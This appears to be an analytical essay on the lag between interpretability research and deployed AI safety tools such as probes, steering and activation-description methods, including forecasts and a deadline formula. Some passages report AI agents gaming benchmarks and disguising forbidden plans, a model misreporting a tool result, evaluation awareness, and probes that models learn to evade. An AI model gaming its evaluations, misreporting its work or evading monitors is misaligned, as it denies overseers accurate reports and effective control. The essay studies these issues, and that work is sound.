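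But adversarial examples had the clearest measure of the five findings, with a public leaderboard, and companies ignored them for a decade. The leaderboard measured progress on a problem that few companies thought they had. Anthropic, by contrast, used steering in an audit even though it didn't know the right answer. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* says that more confidence in such experiments would require better ways to set the steering strength and detect damage to the model. Good measurement seems to affect how much people should trust a tool more than how soon they try it.

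Whether a simpler method could already do the job explains more of the difference in timing. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other, when the real competition is prompting or fine-tuning. Influence functions have struggled to outperform a language model that just reads the training data, and testing a classifier on another hospital's X-rays can reveal a shortcut without any saliency map. Probes don't fit this explanation, because companies adopted them to save money even though language models already did the job. Steering did worse than prompting in general tests, but prompting was not a good substitute for it in audits.

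Access to the models mattered more than where the inventors worked. Szegedy and several co-authors worked at Google, yet adversarial examples took the longest of the three findings that reached routine use. Anthropic used steering in an audit only two years after Turner and colleagues developed it elsewhere. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations. Companies usually keep those of their strongest models private, so an outsider can publish a finding, but the company's own staff usually have to apply it to those models.

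Orgad and colleagues also blame academic incentives. Journals and conferences accept papers that show no practical use, and reviewers may dismiss a demonstration of practical use as "merely engineering". These incentives probably delay practical use in general. But researchers on all five findings faced much the same incentives, so they cannot explain why one finding took two years and another took eleven.

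Some findings reached use sooner partly because their goals were less ambitious. Adversarial training and probes both reached products for a narrow purpose, blocking certain harmful requests. Researchers have mostly used saliency maps and influence functions for the broader task of finding flaws or harmful influences that nobody has described in advance.

Steering doesn't fully fit this explanation either, since the audits have not established how a model would behave if it believed a test was real. Auditors used steering anyway because even a rough answer was useful. They could also discard incoherent transcripts and repeat the experiment, which a company cannot do with a safeguard that blocks customers. How much error is acceptable in a given use may matter as much as how difficult the problem is.

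### Waiting time and working time

A lag can be split into waiting time, when no system needed the tool, and working time, when some system did and people were trying to make the tool work:

lag = waiting time + working time

The split depends on when the need began. For probes, it could be November 2022, when ChatGPT made chatbots popular, or January 2025, when Anthropic published the cost of using other language models to check conversations. For steering, the need arguably existed from the start if the original problem was toxic text. If the problem was evaluation awareness, the need began around May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which occasionally mentioned being tested, or in September, when Sonnet 4.5 did so much more often.

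| Tool | Start of the need | Waiting time | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | November 2022 | 6 y 1 m | 3 y 2 m |
| Probes | January 2025 | 8 y 3 m | 1 y |
| Steering | August 2023 | None | 2 y 1 m |
| Steering | May 2025 | 1 y 9 m | 4 m |
| Steering | September 2025 | 2 y 1 m | Weeks |

The later dates seem more plausible for both tools, because they refer to the problem each tool addressed. By those dates, probes took about a year of work after the need appeared, and steering took a few months at most. The estimate for probes could easily be off by two years, and the error in the steering estimate could be almost as large as the estimate itself.

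These estimates are also somewhat circular. Lack of use doesn't show that nobody needed a tool, because a company may have failed to notice the problem. A company may also be slow to look for a problem it has no way to treat. Independent signs of need, such as the first models able to help with weapons, are better evidence than the date of adoption, but they are approximate too.

During the waiting years, researchers were learning how to test a defence and why a high probe score can mislead. Without that preparation, the working time might have been longer.

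Kramár and colleagues' experiments give some idea of what the working time involved. For their main comparison, they trained thirteen kinds of probe, each from 100 random starting points. With a typical starting point, the overall error was 6.4% for a plain averaged probe and 2.5% for the best design. Choosing the best starting point instead of a typical one usually lowered the error by only about 0.3 percentage points. Other developers may have to repeat much of the engineering. Alfano and colleagues note that earlier researchers described a way to build probes into model-serving software but did not release it openly.

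Saliency maps had almost no waiting time, so nearly all of their thirteen years count as working time. A finding that addresses a problem models already have can have little or no waiting time and still fail to become a usable tool.

### A tool in use before its publication

Natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences, were in use about three months before the method was published. Anthropic used them in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method on 7 May 2026.

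The method uses two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations for one token, h, and writes a description, z. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training makes the rebuilt version, R(z), as close as possible to the original:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

If the description leaves out something important, the second model usually rebuilds the activations badly. After training, it could recover 60 to 80% of their variation. But the training formula does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable, and they often contain invented details. So the auditors look for themes that recur over several neighbouring tokens and check them with other methods.

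In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic calls the tool an "activation oracle" and leaves the account of its training to "forthcoming work". The paper that followed in May also reported a controlled test in which AI auditors had to discover why a model behaved oddly. Researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed biases in the program that graded its answers. Auditors with the new tool could identify this cause without seeing the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

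The tool reached use quickly even though it takes a lot of compute to run. It generates about 500 tokens to describe the activations at a single token, so running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. That would rule out using it to monitor live conversations, but auditors can run it on selected parts of a suspicious transcript.

Anthropic already had the problem, the model and the auditors. The original inventor, Kit Fraser-Taliente, was in the company's fellowship programme at the time. A company's staff usually can't try an outside finding until it is published. They may have already tried an internal finding, found it useful and written up the results by the time it is published, so counting lags from publication makes internal work look faster than it was. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt independently proposed a similar design, the Consistency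 Lens, in 2023. The lag from that proposal is two to three years, much like the lag for steering.

### Has interpretability had a clear safety success?

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts defended the field against most of its critics but could not name a clear success in safety. He thought the gains so far had come mainly from testing models' behaviour, adjusting their training by trial and error, and designing robust software.

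The example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had begun to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its behaviour, found the causes without studying its activations, and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. Potts said it would have been convincing if advanced interpretability had played a meaningful role.

Potts still favoured long-term investment in interpretability, partly because behavioural tests would eventually start to fail. An example appeared less than two months later in the Sonnet 4.5 system card, which Anthropic published the week before 6 October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In that audit, steering gave evidence that a perfect score in behavioural tests was too favourable.

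A fault in early versions of Opus 4.6 is closer to the GPT-4o example. The model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Korean or another language. People noticed this from its behaviour, then used descriptions of its activations to find the cause. In one case the user mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples.

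In another case, Opus 4.6's behaviour looked more like dishonesty. The auditors had rigged a tool to return 492 as the answer to a sum, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. An attribution graph, which traces how a model's internal steps affect one another, indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and was drawing on that earlier answer. The auditors concluded that it had probably not planned to deceive the user, although its activations suggested that it registered the discrepancy afterwards. With a behavioural test alone, they would have had trouble distinguishing planned deception from reliance on an earlier answer.

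Companies now cite interpretability evidence when they argue that a model is safe. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim, based partly on interpretability investigations, that its assessment found no dangerous hidden goals. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. But neither document shows that interpretability changed a release decision.

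Probes have the most direct safety use, since they help block harmful requests in products. Potts could reasonably exclude them, because a company can use a probe as a low-cost classifier without understanding how the model works.

These events partly answer Potts. Interpretability has helped auditors explain real faults and distrust a misleading test result, which is more than Potts could point to in August 2025. But most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's accounts of its own tools, and in no public case has interpretability stopped a dangerous release after a model passed its behavioural tests.

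## How much can five case histories show?

Five findings are too few to give a reliable average time from finding to usable tool. The main problem, though, is that people write histories only of findings they noticed, and they mostly notice findings that led to something useful. Adding more famous findings would not fix this.

### Findings that nobody remembers

Saliency maps show that a finding can become famous without becoming a dependable safety tool. But a diagnostic from 2016 that three people cited and then forgot could not have been one of the five cases. *Reading History Forward*, an article on historical methods, warns that scholars introduce selection bias when they work backward from what interests them today, and recommends reading the evidence forward instead.

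Medical researchers have tried both directions. In 2008 Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues started from prominent treatments, each with a study claiming it worked that had been cited at least 1,000 times. They then looked up when someone had first described or patented each treatment. According to results quoted by the surgeon David Gorski in Science-Based Medicine, the median lag from first description to highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases took between 14 and 44 years.

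The same article cites a study that followed 101 very promising claims published in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983. By 2003, five had led to a licensed treatment, and one of those treatments was in extensive use. A study that begins with successful treatments leaves out cases like the other 96.

Nobody seems to have followed a set of findings about neural networks forward and counted how many became usable tools. The closest is a study in which Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from a single conference and found that two held up. Each broken defence could have had its own row in the table of lags, with no date for use, but the table has only one row for adversarial examples, and it records a success.

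### Two unfinished cases

Unfinished cases cause a different error, which is easier to calculate. Adversarial examples took 12 years 1 month to reach routine use, probes took 9 years 10 months, and steering took 2 years 8 months. Saliency maps have not become a routine safety check in 13 years. Influence functions have not done so in the 9 years 9 months since March 2017, assuming no company has quietly adopted them.

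| Cases in the average | Average lag to routine use |
|---|---|
| The three finished cases | 8 years 2 months |
| All five, with the unfinished cases at their minimum | At least 9 years 5 months |
| All five, with influence functions counted from 1974 | At least 17 years 11 months |

Leaving out the unfinished cases makes the average at least 15 months too short. The true average could be far higher, and it has no finite value if saliency maps never become a dependable check. Moving just the start date for influence functions nearly doubles the minimum.

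The median of all five cases is much steadier. It must lie between 9 years 10 months and 12 years 1 month, even if neither unfinished case ever produces a usable safety tool. This range describes only these five cases, and a different five could easily have a different median.

Leaving out unfinished cases can also make progress look faster than it is. The lag to routine use falls from twelve years for a finding from 2013 to under ten for one from 2016 and under three for one from 2023. But a finding from August 2023 could count as finished by December 2026 only if it reached routine use in less than three and a half years. Any finding from that year that needs a decade will not be in routine use yet, and may still be obscure.

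### Seventeen years in medicine

Writers on health policy often repeat that research takes an average of 17 years to reach patients. *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found few of them comparable, because they timed different things.

Three of the studies reached the figure of 17 years in different ways. One added up durations from several other studies to cover the whole path from original research to practice. Another traced papers on newborn care back through four generations of citations. The third gave 17 years as the upper limit for turning a drug discovery into a product. Morris and colleagues suggest that the studies may agree partly because citation indexes and people's memories make longer lags hard to measure.

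An error of a few years matters to anyone judging whether research was worth the money. In one British estimate, heart-disease research returned 9% a year from health benefits alone, assuming a 17-year lag. The return was 13% with a 10-year lag and 6% with a 25-year lag.

The five AI findings look fast beside the medical ones, partly because the field is young. Adversarial training reached the controlled-test milestone, the one most like a highly cited clinical study, in about four years, and probes reached it in about eight. But a finding from December 2013 can't yet have a lag longer than 13 years, and the middle half of the medical cases starts at 14.

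There are also good reasons to expect software to move faster than medicine. New drugs in the United States have typically taken seven or eight years to go from the start of clinical testing to approval. A company can test a new monitor on recorded conversations in an afternoon, run it beside the old one on real traffic, as Anthropic did with its probes, and switch it off if it fails. Medicine may also be unusually slow. One study of manufactured products, including some drugs, found about seven years between academic research and commercial sale.

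### Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s two US agencies studied how much basic research contributes to technology and reached opposite conclusions. The Defense Department's Project Hindsight spent about 40 person-years tracing the origins of 20 weapons systems, many of them upgrades such as the Minuteman II missile. In a 1967 summary, *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson compared new weapons with similar ones in use 10 to 20 years earlier. Only 10% of the innovations that made the new weapons better already existed when engineers designed the older ones. The project concluded that recent science done without a practical aim had contributed very little.

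The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a reply called TRACES. It traced the origins of new civilian technologies, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, as far back as the 1850s. Its history of magnetic ferrites, a material used in early computer memories, began with crystal chemistry in 1895. About 70% of the events it identified were research done with no application in mind.

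Hindsight looked back only 20 years. In TRACES, 70% of the undirected research had happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the research that aimed at an application. The effect of Hindsight's shorter window can be estimated from these shares. Take 100 events from TRACES, 70 of them undirected:

| | Undirected research | Everything else | Undirected share |
|---|---|---|---|
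| No time limit | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Last 20 years only | 21 | 19 to 30 | 41% to 53% |

The lower figure for "everything else" applies if all of it was as old as the research aimed at an application. The higher figure applies if all of it was recent, as the final development work mostly would be. With either figure, a 20-year window removes much of the contribution from undirected research but leaves it at two-fifths or more, so the window explains only part of the disagreement.

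The two studies also counted differently. Hindsight counted an event only if a new idea was followed by an engineering application, which could exclude a purely scientific discovery. TRACES let each team of researchers decide which work had been undirected. The subjects differed too, since an upgraded missile, which Hindsight would cover, probably needs less new science than the first video recorder, which TRACES covered.

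A historian of probes would have the same trouble. Looking back five years from Google's announcement of January 2026, the historian would find company engineers working on long prompts, false alarms and the cost of checking every conversation, but would miss Alain and Bengio's paper and the dispute over control tasks. Looking back ten years would bring in both, and the historian would trace the whole line of work to exploratory research.

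A later study, Project Retrosight, started from grants. According to SSTI, a US innovation policy organisation, it examined 29 projects on heart disease and stroke in Australia, Canada and the UK. It found that over 15 to 20 years, clinical research had more effect on society, while basic research had more effect on other academic work. Starting from grants allows the sample to include unsuccessful projects, although 15 to 20 years may still be too short to judge basic research.

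### Would someone have invented probes anyway?

A funder wants to know how much sooner a tool arrived because of exploratory research. The lag doesn't measure that. The relevant quantity is

time gained = date of the tool without the earlier research − actual date of the tool

Suppose Google's engineers would have needed six extra months to invent probes themselves. Then the 2016 paper brought the tool forward by six months, even though the tool came more than nine years after the paper.

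The case that applied researchers would have managed is strong. A probe is a logistic regression, a method that statisticians had used for decades. An engineer with a model's activations and labelled conversations would probably have tried one early. Steering needs only an average and a subtraction, and four groups published related versions of it in 2023, so no single group was essential. Sherwin and Isenson's result suggests that in the 10 to 20 years before engineers build a new system, they can produce most of what it needs.

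Vannevar Bush, who directed US military research during the Second World War, made the classic argument on the other side when he said that the war's technological advances were possible "only because we had a large backlog of scientific data" (quoted in The New Atlantis, 2020). Bush was campaigning for public funding of basic research, so he had reason to emphasise the backlog. But the steering papers of 2023 did have a backlog to build on, made up of ten years of arithmetic on word representations and the earlier research on probes. That work may have left only a short step to steering, which would explain why four groups took it at about the same time.

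Need alone doesn't reliably produce a tool, either. Influence functions became practical for large models only after researchers who wanted faster training had developed the necessary approximation.

Applied researchers would probably have reinvented the formulas for probes and steering within months of needing them. Learning how such methods fail took years of published attacks and defences, which a company preparing a release would have struggled to compress into a few months. Exploratory work on these tools may therefore have saved more time by showing how they fail than by inventing them. No study has tested this, and it would be hard to test.

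### Adoption and protection

The dates for use and routine use record when organisations adopted a method, whether or not it protects anyone. Morris and colleagues mention that doctors widely gave lidocaine to heart-attack patients as a precaution for 25 years without evidence that it worked. It took six years for clot-dissolving drugs, which were supported by evidence, to receive a standard recommendation.

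A safeguard can also fail without its owner noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary of the company's report. The classifiers had been in service since May 2025, so the gap covered most of the time that the table of lags counts them as in use.

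It is harder still to tell whether a safeguard works against misaligned behaviour by the model itself. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. FAR.AI's summary of its July workshop, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), lists probes that a model learns to evade among the field's unreliable instruments.

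A low estimate of risk doesn't show that the safeguards work, either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for several separate reasons. It argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment across all situations was very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. If the first reason is good enough, the estimate can be right even if the safeguards are weak. The safeguards might also be strong, but a model that can't cause a catastrophe doesn't test whether they would prevent one.

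Outside reviewers have had limited means to check this argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined it for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

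Developers would need steering and internal monitoring if a capable model turned against them, but the dates when these tools were adopted don't show that they would work. Models' limited capabilities may not remain a reason for confidence for long. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

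## Can AI systems that do research shorten the lag?

A finding becomes a safety tool in roughly five steps. Someone has the idea, builds a version that works, tests it, adapts it to real traffic, and persuades the people responsible for a product to switch it on. AI systems that write code and run experiments could speed up every step, but probably not equally.

Suppose the steps take one, three, three, three and two months, for a total of a year, which is about how long probes took once companies wanted them. If AI makes the first three steps ten times as fast, they shrink from seven months to about three weeks, but the last two still take five months, so the whole process takes 5.7 months. Making the first three steps instantaneous would save only another three weeks. Faster safety research would also have done little to shorten the years before there were chatbots that needed probes.

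### A search through 2,500 probe designs

The work on Gemini's probes gives direct evidence about the first three steps. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs. A language model rewrites a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become examples for the next round. They supplied a short script for an attention probe, and one long run generated and scored about 2,500 designs. They estimate that this closed about half the gap in test error between the original probe and the best possible one.

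The final design had an overall error of 2.53%, down from 3.53% for the attention probe. AlphaEvolve arrived at something like the team's own MultiMax idea of keeping only the highest scores, although the starting script did not contain that idea.

But the score that guided the search left out known jailbreaks and false alarms on long prompts, and the final design was worse than the original on both. It missed 11.3% of the jailbreaks, compared with 2.4% for the original, and wrongly flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts, compared with none.

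Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to improve a prompt for writing attacks on the probes. In early runs, it favoured some attacks that were so long they crashed the server, because the scoring program counted a missing answer as a successful attack. The team fixed the rule but found that such surprises were common. They recommend starting with a small run, checking its results against measures that the search is not optimising, and repairing the score before a larger run. Setting up a trustworthy score took a lot of work, even though trying another design had become easy.

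### Agents that run whole experiments

In 2026, researchers gave AI agents more of the job. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. Their problem was how a weak model can usefully train a stronger one, which stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The measure was the performance gap recovered:

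PGR = (trained strong model − weak teacher) / (best possible strong model − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60% and training brings a strong model that could reach 80% to 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. Two human researchers spent seven days on four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, which took 800 hours of work across the nine copies and cost about $18,000.

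Their best method also worked on new mathematics problems (0.94), but less well on code (0.47). The second-best method made results on code worse. Some agents avoided solving the problem as intended, for example by running a program to see whether it worked when the model was supposed to predict this. Anthropic disqualified those entries.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a task closer to everyday safety work. For each of ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the fault out of a small model. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks, but a separate benchmark was hidden from them.

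The score was a geometric mean, so a poor result on any one benchmark lowered it sharply. A method that closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53%, but a geometric mean of zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

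For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The cost difference is clearer, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

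A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan.

Agents are also getting better at longer tasks. METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take people. In its original results, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks for the November update and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under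 other assumptions, but that the task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is nearly five months of progress at one doubling every four months.

### Real traffic and trust

There is less evidence that AI speeds up the last two steps. When Anthropic applied the best method from its April experiment to Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, the improvement was not statistically significant. Anthropic tested only one idea, with a simple way of scoring.

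In a later, more successful trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best reached 65% on a simulated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising the score on that same kind of audit, and no customers used the model it trained.

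Adapting a probe to real traffic also means changing the software that runs a model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on that kind of software. These results suggest that AI can already take over a good deal of routine work, but that the engineering behind a live monitor may still need people.

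Trust depends partly on who makes the decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. People at the company still choose priorities, judge the results and decide whether to deploy a system.

This step can be short without help from AI if a mistake would do little harm. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* points out that outside researchers published activation oracles, which describe a model's activations in words, in December 2025. By April 2026 Anthropic had used a tool based on them to audit Claude Mythos Preview. Auditors can treat such a description as one clue among several, which limits the harm if it is wrong.

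### Questions without a score

Both experiments with agents used problems that a program could score. Anthropic chose its problem for that reason, and says that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as recognising a bus in a picture. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is also systematically wrong. Deciding whether test results show that a very capable model is safe may be one of these. A developer can't test the model by releasing it where it could do serious harm, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests and probes.

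In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't depend on this, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers doesn't solve the problem, because it removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

Past work suggests that AI systems doing research could improve test scores without improving safety. Many of the defences against adversarial images that failed in 2018 had stopped only the standard attack. An automated search that rewarded defences for surviving a fixed attack would probably have found many more like them. The problem was worse for saliency maps. The standard automatic test gave higher scores to maps that were, if anything, slightly less useful to people, so thousands of agents working to improve that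 score might have added nothing to safety.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about combining evidence. Suppose each of five tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but still one in ten if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce far more studies than people can compare.

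Recent measurements support the distinction between crisp and fuzzy work. AI is currently much better at improving a score than at deciding what to measure. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct agents that create benchmarks and found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas.

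### Unfinished research as a guide for AI

If AI can finish a line of research quickly, it may be worth starting work that people have no time to complete. Nesov (2025) makes this argument in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Nesov reasons that people can point future AI researchers towards a partly developed theory, but where none exists, they have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. Partial progress can therefore be valuable even if people would need decades to make it practical. Nesov had in mind subjects such as decision theory more than interpretability, which could plausibly be useful sooner anyway.

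The argument requires that existing research influence what AI systems that do research work on and how, but not that powerful AI have a good chance of arriving late. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that existing research does have this influence. Their agents began by reviewing published work, and 98% of the methods they proposed for flattery built on one published approach. According to Anthropic, the agents also used activation steering to produce cleaner training examples for flattery. In a single run without the literature review, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap, compared with 29.4% with the review.

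Giving the agents a specific human idea to start from made no difference in a comparison of 30 runs with an idea and 30 without. But both groups read the same literature, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents could have managed without human research.

One objection from readers of Nesov's post was that the AI may be misaligned, in which case its research can't be trusted. This objection is strong for theories that nobody can check, and weaker for results that people can test themselves. Another reader concluded that if AI help is coming soon, people should first work on ways to verify an approach, so that they can hand it over to the AI.

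A second objection was that someone has to choose to pursue the research. If a company's leaders, or the agents they defer to, don't find a direction credible, it may get no computing power. One reader replied that outside researchers could use public models. Others expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research, and perhaps to withhold their strongest models from the public, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos Preview. The $18,000 experiment shows that outsiders could still afford some of this work, though they couldn't do it on a company's private models.

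Work on unfinished theory also takes time away from work on present systems. One reader guessed that short timelines make long-term research about a tenth as useful, but gave no calculation. The reader also warned that a mistaken theory could mislead future AI. This danger is realistic because the agents rely on published methods.

The last objection is that AI also speeds up the development of more powerful AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The assessment also found that AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most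 informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the assessment as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, although he thought a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

If AI doubles the speed of both alignment and capabilities research, a safety tool and a danger that were each four years away will both arrive in two. Chen and colleagues suspect that AI will speed up alignment research less than capabilities research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. But some serious faults may appear only when a model works for days, and researchers may need many such runs to measure them.

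## How does a deadline change the value of exploratory work?

Faster research doesn't help if the danger arrives faster too, so a funder has to weigh a project's lag against the time that may be left. A simple formula can help:

value = p × B × S(L)

Here p is the chance that the project ever produces a usable tool, B is the benefit if the tool is ready in time, and S(L) is the probability that the deadline has not arrived after a lag of L years. The deadline is the point at which AI becomes able to cause the catastrophe that the tool should help prevent. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord forecasts when a similar point will arrive. In July 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that his forecast was for AI able to take over the world if it wanted to, and he called its arrival "the deadline for alignment".

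Suppose the deadline has the same chance, q, of arriving in every year until it comes. Then

S(L) = (1 − q)^L = 2^(−L/M)

where M is the median deadline, the number of years after which it is as likely as not to have arrived. S(L) halves each time the lag grows by M. If M is four years, a project that takes four years has a 50% chance of being in time, and one that takes eight years has a 25% chance.

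### Nine years against two

Probes took about nine years to reach a public product, and steering took about two to reach an audit. With a median deadline of four years, the chances that projects with these lags finish in time are

S(9) = 2^(−9/4) = 0.21

S(2) = 2^(−2/4) = 0.71

If the two projects cost the same and are equally likely to succeed, the slower one must bring 3.4 times the benefit (0.71 / 0.21) to be equally worth funding. Only the difference between the lags matters, so the multiple is always 2^(7/M).

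| Median deadline | Nine-year project in time | Two-year project in time | Benefit the slower project needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% | 25% | 128 times |
| 4 years | 21% | 71% | 3.4 times |
| 10 years | 54% | 87% | 1.6 times |
| 24 years | 77% | 94% | 1.2 times |

Some serious forecasters hold views close to the top row, and others hold views close to the bottom row. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They meant AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. These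 forecasts are for different events, and neither event is quite the deadline in the formula. But someone who uses the first date as the deadline has almost no reason to fund a nine-year project, while someone who uses the second can nearly ignore the lag.

A multiple of 3.4 is smaller than it may sound, because a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, as Ord points out in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He also does a similar calculation for writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its value. Using his median date of 2038, which is twelve years away, the formula gives 75%.

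The slower project needs an even larger benefit to match the faster one if it is also less likely to work. If the two-year project has a 50% chance of success and the nine-year project has a 10% chance, the slower one needs about 17 times the benefit.

The formula only organises a funder's judgements. Nobody has measured p, B or M, and the five case histories give only a rough value for L. The histories can't be used to estimate p, because they leave out the findings that everyone forgot.

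### If AI speeds up the work

AI systems that do research might halve the nine-year lag. With a four-year median, that would reduce the multiple from 3.4 to 2^(2.5/4), or about 1.5. But this assumes AI speeds up only the slower project. The table shows how the multiple changes if AI speeds up other things too.

| What AI makes twice as fast | Slow lag | Fast lag | Median deadline | Benefit the slower project needs |
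|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 years | 2 years | 4 years | 3.4 times |
| The slower project | 4.5 years | 2 years | 4 years | 1.5 times |
| Both projects | 4.5 years | 1 year | 4 years | 1.8 times |
| Both projects and progress towards the deadline | 4.5 years | 1 year | 2 years | 3.4 times |

In the last row, everything happens in half the time, so the comparison gives the same result as it did originally. AI assistance favours exploratory work only if it shortens the lag by more than it brings the deadline forward.

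### Lags and deadlines that vary

Nobody knows a project's lag in advance, and this uncertainty makes slow-looking work more valuable than its average lag suggests. Adversarial examples, probes and steering took 11 years 5 months, 9 years 3 months and 2 years 1 month, respectively, to reach their first safety use on a real system. With a four-year median deadline, their chances of being in time would have been 14%, 20% and 70%. The average is 35%, compared with 27% for a project certain to take their average lag of 7 years 7 months. Steering contributes two-thirds of the three projects' expected value.

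The gain disappears if the average includes failures. Saliency maps have no safety use yet, and influence functions have no public one. Counting both as zero lowers the average for all five to 21%, the same as for a project certain to succeed after nine years.

A deeper problem with using nine years for probes is that about eight of those years may have passed before any company needed them. A finding that deals with a problem models already have might need only a year of work, which would give it an 84% chance of being ready before the deadline. A finding about a problem that hasn't appeared yet would have to wait, but more capable models would probably bring both the problem and the deadline closer, so the wait would be shorter when the deadline is sooner. The formula treats the lag and the deadline as independent, so it probably undervalues exploratory work.

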